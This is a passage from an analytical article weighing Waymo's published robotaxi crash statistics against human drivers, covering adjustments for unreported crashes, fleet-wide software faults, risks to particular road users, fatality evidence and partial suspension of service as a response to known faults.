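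Because some human crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Chance can't explain the result for serious injuries either. With only three crashes, the estimate is imprecise, but the true reduction is still plausibly between about 85 and 99 per cent.

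The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't directly show that Waymo meets the British standard. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone. As an invented example, if careful drivers covered 80 per cent of the miles but had only 30 per cent of the crashes, Waymo's cars would have 86 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than careful drivers, and 52 per cent fewer injury crashes of any kind. Careful drivers would have to be far safer than that to match Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes.

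Waymo's researchers developed the method, and peer-reviewed journals published it. The company also publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, though they still have to rely on its crash reports. The closest thing to an independent check is a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles of Waymo driving, but Waymo supplied data for it and collaborated on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. *Automated vehicles* also warns that results from one company may not apply to others or to Britain.

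The strongest argument for relying on these averages is that delay also hurts people. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Waymo also cites RAND Corporation research, which found that introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

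That assumes the robotaxis replace human driving. If people take a robotaxi instead of a train, or empty cars drive around between passengers, total mileage rises. Waymo's cars have 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as more than 18 per cent of their miles replace miles that somebody would have driven. This seems very likely for a taxi service. Waymo uses the wrong test when it says that crashes would increase overall only if it raised total mileage by more than 80 per cent.

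### What an average can miss

Critics of this argument can accept that the average is good. The former NHTSA adviser who wrote in IEEE Spectrum argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes can go unnoticed until an unusual situation exposes them. Her examples include cars from the now-closed robotaxi service Cruise driving through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines.

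Self-driving cars make some mistakes that few people would. These are harder for others to anticipate, since a pedestrian can see that a driver is looking at a phone but can't see a fault in a car's software. But being hit by a car for a strange reason is no worse than being hit for a familiar one, so strangeness alone can't outweigh a large reduction in injuries. Some failures that seem peculiar to machines are also common among human drivers, such as passing stopped school buses.

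A stronger objection is that one mistake can spread across a whole fleet. In a week of 4 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about three injury crashes at their average rate, compared with 15 for human drivers. If a faulty update made the cars ten times as dangerous for that week, they would have about 27. Yet over the full 271 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent. Waymo combines all its software versions in the comparison because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Once the company notices a fault, it can correct it in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

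The average could also hide harm to particular groups of people. Waymo's figures show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which is good evidence that the average isn't hiding harm to any of these groups as a whole. Waymo's cars had seven pedestrian crashes, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. If nine of those 93 would have injured a child, Waymo's cars would have done no worse for children even if all seven of their crashes had injured one. The expected number of crashes involving wheelchair users might be only one, which is too few to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous for them. Under the British draft, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

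The crash figures leave out some harm. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car, to match how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison excludes that crash. It also excludes illegal passes of school buses in which nobody is hit, and stalled robotaxis that delay ambulances. Regulators need separate counts of traffic violations, near misses and blocked emergency vehicles.

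The figures include deaths, but these are too rare to support a conclusion. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had four fatal crashes over the same 271 million miles. Waymo's cars can have had at most three, since only three of their crashes caused serious injury or death. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 43 per cent of the time. If human drivers would have had 15 over a billion miles, the chance of an equally dangerous fleet having three or fewer would be about one in 5,000. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need another three and a half years to reach a billion miles, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

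Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This makes it more plausible that the cars will save lives, but past human crashes can't include the new kinds of crash that worry the critics.

A good average safety record is a reason to keep a fleet on the road, but not to tolerate a known fault. The company can often restrict its cars only in the situations where the fault matters. By Waymo's estimate, suspending its whole service for ten weeks would result in about nine more serious-injury crashes. If the fault concerned school buses, and the fleet drove 5 per cent of its miles during the hours when they run, suspending service only during those hours for the same ten weeks would result in less than half of one additional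 crash on average.
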